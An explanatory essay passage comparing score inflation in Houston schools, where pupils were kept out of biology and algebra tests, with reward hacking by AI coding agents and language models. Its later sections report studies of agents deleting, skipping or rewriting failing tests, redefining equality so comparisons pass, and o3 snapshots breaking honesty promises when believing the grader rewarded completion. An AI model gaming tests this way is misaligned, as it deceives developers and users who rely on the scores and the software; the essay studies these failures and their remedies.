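An analysis by the campaign group Community Voices for Public Education, published by the Network for Public Education, indicates how many pupils missed the biology test. Ninth-graders have to take English I, so the number taking that test approximates the size of the year group. In preliminary results for 2024, about 70% as many pupils took biology as took English I, compared with the usual figure of nearly 90%. The group inferred that the missing pupils were mostly recent immigrants, English learners and pupils with disabilities who had done badly in eighth grade.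 The totals don't show whether that is true, but an exception for the advanced class would certainly have left a stronger group taking the test.

Biology was also where results improved most. In 2023, 40% of Houston's test-takers were at grade level in biology, against 57% statewide, according to Houston ISD's *The Houston Comeback* (2025). KPRC's *Houston ISD Superintendent Mike Miles talks STAAR performance on last day* (2024) reported that a year later the figure had risen 14 points across the district and 18 points at NES schools. Miles called it the biggest surprise in the results. The Algebra I pass rate rose three points in both Houston and the state, according to Community Voices' figures. Schools had much less room to postpone algebra, because it was the first high school math course.

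A rough calculation suggests that postponement could explain anything from a modest part of the 14-point rise to most of it, but probably not all. If 90 of 100 ninth-graders would normally take biology and 36 of them would reach grade level, the rate is 40%. If schools postpone the course for 20 pupils, none of whom would have reached grade level, the rate becomes 36 out of 70, or 51%, a rise of 11 points without any extra learning. If five of the 20 would have reached grade level, the rate becomes 31 out of 70, or 44%, a rise of only four points.

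The later results are harder to explain this way. Pupils who put off biology in 2024 would normally have taken it in 2025, which should have brought the average back down. Instead, Houston's two-year gain reached 23 points by June 2025, according to the policy group Texas 2036. Some of the further rise could have come from schools that joined NES that year and postponed biology for the first time. The pupils who had waited were also a year older and had taken an extra year of science, which may have helped them but makes their scores a poor comparison with those of earlier ninth-graders. A fairer measure would be the share of each entering ninth-grade class that reaches grade level in biology by the end of tenth grade.

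Houston's algebra results are some evidence of real improvement. The share of test-takers at grade level rose 17 percentage points in two years, to 51%. In *STAAR scores matter to economic opportunity. Here's what this year's show* (2025), the education group Good Reason Houston checked whether fewer pupils taking the test explained the rise. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of pupils taking the algebra test fell by less than enrolment did, which makes large-scale exclusion unlikely. The group published no such check for biology.

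Total numbers can still hide changes in which pupils take which test. The Texas Observer commentary cites a Texas Monthly report that ten NES middle schools had cut eighth-grade algebra enrolment by more than half. Strong pupils who would have taken the algebra test took the ordinary eighth-grade test instead, which raised its average. Houston ISD's *NES students saw largest STAAR gains in 2026* reports that the number of eighth-graders in Algebra I has since almost doubled.

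In 2026, 94% of Houston's biology test-takers passed, up three points from the year before, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out. Houston ISD posts strongest gains in Algebra I* (2026). Houston also beat the state average of 71% for reaching grade level, a higher standard than passing, the Texas Tribune reported. The state average had risen nine points that year, so some of Houston's latest gain probably had causes outside the district. KPRC's *HISD achievement gaps are shrinking as STAAR scores rise* (2026) reported that Wheatley, whose failing ratings had triggered the takeover, received an A.

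High school ratings in Texas also depend on how many pupils the state considers ready for college, a career or the military. A school could earn this credit for a pupil who completed an online course called Texas College Bridge, even if the pupil then failed the college-readiness test. The Texas Observer commentary, drawing on district records, reports that Houston placed about half of all juniors at NES high schools in a class built around the course, and pulled nearly 2,000 of them out of Algebra II to do so. The commentary argues that the purpose was to raise ratings. The state has decided to stop giving credit for the course.

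## How far the case works as an analogy for AI systems

Many AI systems learn from a score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A coding agent is an AI system that edits and runs software. Its score often comes from tests, which are short programs that each check whether the code gives the right result in one case. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) gives two coding examples: writing the expected answers into the program and changing the tests.

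The Texas case maps fairly easily onto a coding agent. The school and the agent are both optimizers, which search for actions that raise a score. In both cases the score is the pass rate, which is a proxy for learning in the school and for working software in the agent's case. Exempting a pupil corresponds to removing a test.

Suppose an AI agent is working on a program that passes 68 of its 100 tests and needs to pass 70%. If the agent deletes three failing tests, the program passes 68 of 97, or 70.1%, even though the agent has fixed no bugs. The arithmetic is the same as for the 300-pupil Texas school, at a third of the scale. But the agent can be certain of the result because it can run the tests first and see which ones fail. The school had to guess which pupils would fail, so its exemptions only improved its chance of the higher rating.

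### AI systems and developers that change what counts

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, quote a developer whose AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests failed. To measure this kind of behaviour, they altered the tests in existing sets of coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told agents to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so they counted any pass as cheating.

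On tasks drawn from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of those with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On shorter problems with one changed answer, it cheated on only 2.9%. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the contradictory tests, they modified the tests more than 79% of the time. That category includes both deleting and rewriting tests, so the share that resembles excluding students is unknown. The tasks also had no honest solution, whereas a Texas school could always try teaching. For that reason, and because newer models have replaced the ones in the study, the rates are poor estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

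Skipping a test is more like an exemption than deleting the test is. A programmer can mark a test so that the testing software skips it or treats its failure as expected. The test stays in the file but a failure no longer counts, much as a Texas pupil in special education could take the state test without affecting the school's rating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists adding such marks among the ways coding agents tamper with tests. In one case, an agent working on the web browser qutebrowser planned to change the rule for skipping certain tests because a feature did not work in some versions of the underlying software. Programmers also skip tests for that reason, so the planned change is as hard to judge as some learning-disability labels were.

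In everyday projects, coding agents do not seem to delete tests unusually often. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 contributions to Java projects in which an agent had taken part with 95,759 that showed no trace of one. Within the same project, and for changes of similar size, the odds that a contribution deleted tests were 23% to 49% lower when an agent had taken part. But the sample includes only accepted contributions, so it leaves out any change that was rejected because a reviewer caught an agent deleting an inconvenient test.

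Programmers can also have honest reasons for deleting tests. Milanese and colleagues cite older research in which programmers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code the tests checked no longer existed.

A model can shrink the pool of questions it is scored on by declining some of them. If its score is accuracy on the questions it answers, a model that would get 68 of 100 right can reach 70.1% by declining three that it would have got wrong. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that a model can lower its error rate "simply by refusing more often". The gain can be large: in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), accuracy on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, came close to perfect when researchers kept only the 20% of answers that their method rated most reliable. Because the researchers made the selection, the result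 is evidence of how much selection can raise a score, but it doesn't show that models decline questions for that purpose.

Declining can also be the right choice, since a wrong answer may be worse than none. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer costs τ and a refusal earns nothing, where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. They then divide the total by the number of all questions, including those the model declined. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering is worth on average

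(1 − τ)q − τ(1 − q) = q − τ

so declining pays whenever q is below τ. The formula for Texas exemptions contains the matching term T − q, with the rating threshold T in place of τ. The researchers can set τ according to how much harm a wrong answer does. Texas chose T as a standard for schools, and it had nothing to do with which pupils ought to count.

AI developers can leave out low scores by choosing which of their models to report. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site uses the votes to score each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

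To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The margins of error were around 20 points either way, so chance can easily produce a 17-point gap between identical copies. A developer who publishes only the better score benefits from luck. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The better of two identical copies would then score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is genuine.

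Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other companies' private versions, so they do not know how much Meta gained. Most of them worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclose that some had entered their own models. The analogy with schools is also weaker here, because the optimizer is a company and it discards whole results, more like a pupil who takes an exam 27 times and reports the best mark.

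### Types of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures of a measure by cause. Publishing the best of 27 scores is an example of what they call regressional Goodhart. The measure equals the goal plus some noise, so the highest score tends to reflect lucky error as well as real quality. This happens with every imperfect measure, even if everyone acts in good faith.

Exempting pupils works differently. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a teacher who changes test scores, which alters the measure and leaves learning as it was. They call this metric manipulation. When one party sets the measure and another responds to it, as with a state and its schools, they class the failure as adversarial. If the response is to an incentive, they call it a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In their model, the incentive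 adds the measure to whatever the other party already wanted:

school's goals under the ratings = school's original goals + the state's measure

The school then finds something that affects the measure and that the state had overlooked or assumed was fixed. In Texas, this was which pupils counted. A coding agent that deletes tests does the same, with the developer in the place of the state. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that "adversarial" may be too broad a category to be useful. The word is an odd description of a committee that gives a struggling child the benefit of the doubt.

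### A published comparison and its critics

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) list schools and AI in one table of what they call proxy failure, along with drug addiction and the signals animals use to attract mates. They argue that the same pressure arises whenever rewards or selection depend on a proxy that can be raised without serving the goal. This pressure can lead to failure without anyone intending it, but does not always do so, because other constraints can hold it in check.

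In the education row of their table, the government sets the incentives and schools and teachers respond. In two of the AI rows, the AI architecture takes the government's place, and the strategies or outcomes open to it compete with each other. On this reading, a model in training is more like a whole state, where the methods that raise ratings spread, than like one school. This describes training well, because a model can learn to cheat without planning to. An attempt that happens to remove a failing test scores well, and training then makes that behaviour more likely.

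The journal published 20 commentaries with the article. One critic objected that the theory equates deliberate choice with natural selection, which has no purpose. John and colleagues replied that they claimed only a functional equivalence, which explains why proxies can fail in both settings. That justifies comparing how schools and AI systems raise their scores, but not inferring the motives of one from the other. Another critic argued that terms such as "goal" and "agent" mislead in a general theory. John and colleagues answered that failure always depends on whose goal is considered. By that reasoning, an exemption that misled the state could be a success for the school.

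Fernández-Dols (*On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, 2024) argued that proxies should not be classed as successes or failures, because abstract goals rarely translate into a single concrete measure. John and colleagues thought this went too far, since an imperfect measure can still approximate a worthwhile goal. Fernández-Dols's objection has little force against exclusion, because even without an exact definition of learning, it is clear that a school teaches nothing by removing nine pupils from the count.

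### Where schools and AI systems differ

A school is a group of people with mixed motives, many of whom care about teaching. Relabelling a pupil required a committee's agreement and risked an investigation, and even schools close to a higher rating relabelled few pupils. A coding agent can delete a test with a single command. Schools received one rating a year, while an agent in training may receive a score after each of thousands of attempts.

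An agent's behaviour can also change sharply with its instructions. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by replacing loose instructions with strict ones. On the harder tasks, letting it stop and ask for human help cut cheating from 54% to 9%, although the same option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

Researchers can run experiments on a model that nobody could run on a school. Figlio's suspension records could not show how far Florida principals had acted deliberately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded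 honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is good evidence that the later model responded more strongly to what it believed the grader would reward.

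The snapshots had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. Their method does not distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. It also measured broken promises, so it provides only indirect evidence about removing tests.

In a separate experiment, a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour toward the grader's preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The Texas and Florida studies did not test whether relabelling pupils makes a school more willing to game its ratings in other ways.

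### Lessons that carry over

Removing likely failures raises a pass rate in the same way whether the cases are pupils, tests or questions. One remedy is to report the denominator, since a score of 70.1% means little unless readers know it covers 97 of 100 cases. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing the error rates of models when they answer the same share of questions. *I-CALM* makes the model give its best guess after each refusal, so that researchers can also check the answers it withheld. The Texas Education Agency made a similar check when it recalculated its ratings with every available score.

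Fixing the set of cases beforehand also works for both schools and AI systems. If the developer always divides by the original 100 tests, deleting three failing tests leaves the score at 68%. *SpecBench* (2026) adds a second, hidden set of tests to each of 30 programming tasks and compares the agent's results on the hidden and visible tests. A fixed set is harder to maintain in a live project, where programmers must sometimes remove tests for features that no longer exist. Someone other than the agent can approve those removals. Texas left the equivalent decisions to committees that included the school's own staff.

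Closing one route to cheating may shift the behaviour to another, as Choi found in Texas after the 1999 rule change. Zhong and colleagues closed a route for coding agents by making the tests read-only. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by modifying tests. But agents could still write code that recognised a particular test, or redefine "equal" so that every comparison came out true. This is weaker evidence than Choi's, because it shows only that other routes stayed open, while Choi's suggests that schools actually moved to a new one. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on the ordinary tasks.

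Other lessons are supported only by the resemblance between the two cases. Texas schools had the strongest incentive to exempt pupils when they were near a rating threshold. Coding agents might likewise tamper more when they are only a few tests short of passing, but experiments with impossible tasks cannot show whether they do. Nor does the schools' moderate response indicate how often AI systems will exclude cases. The harm also falls on different people. A special education label could deprive a pupil of an education or bring help the pupil needed, whereas a deleted test harms whoever relies on the software.
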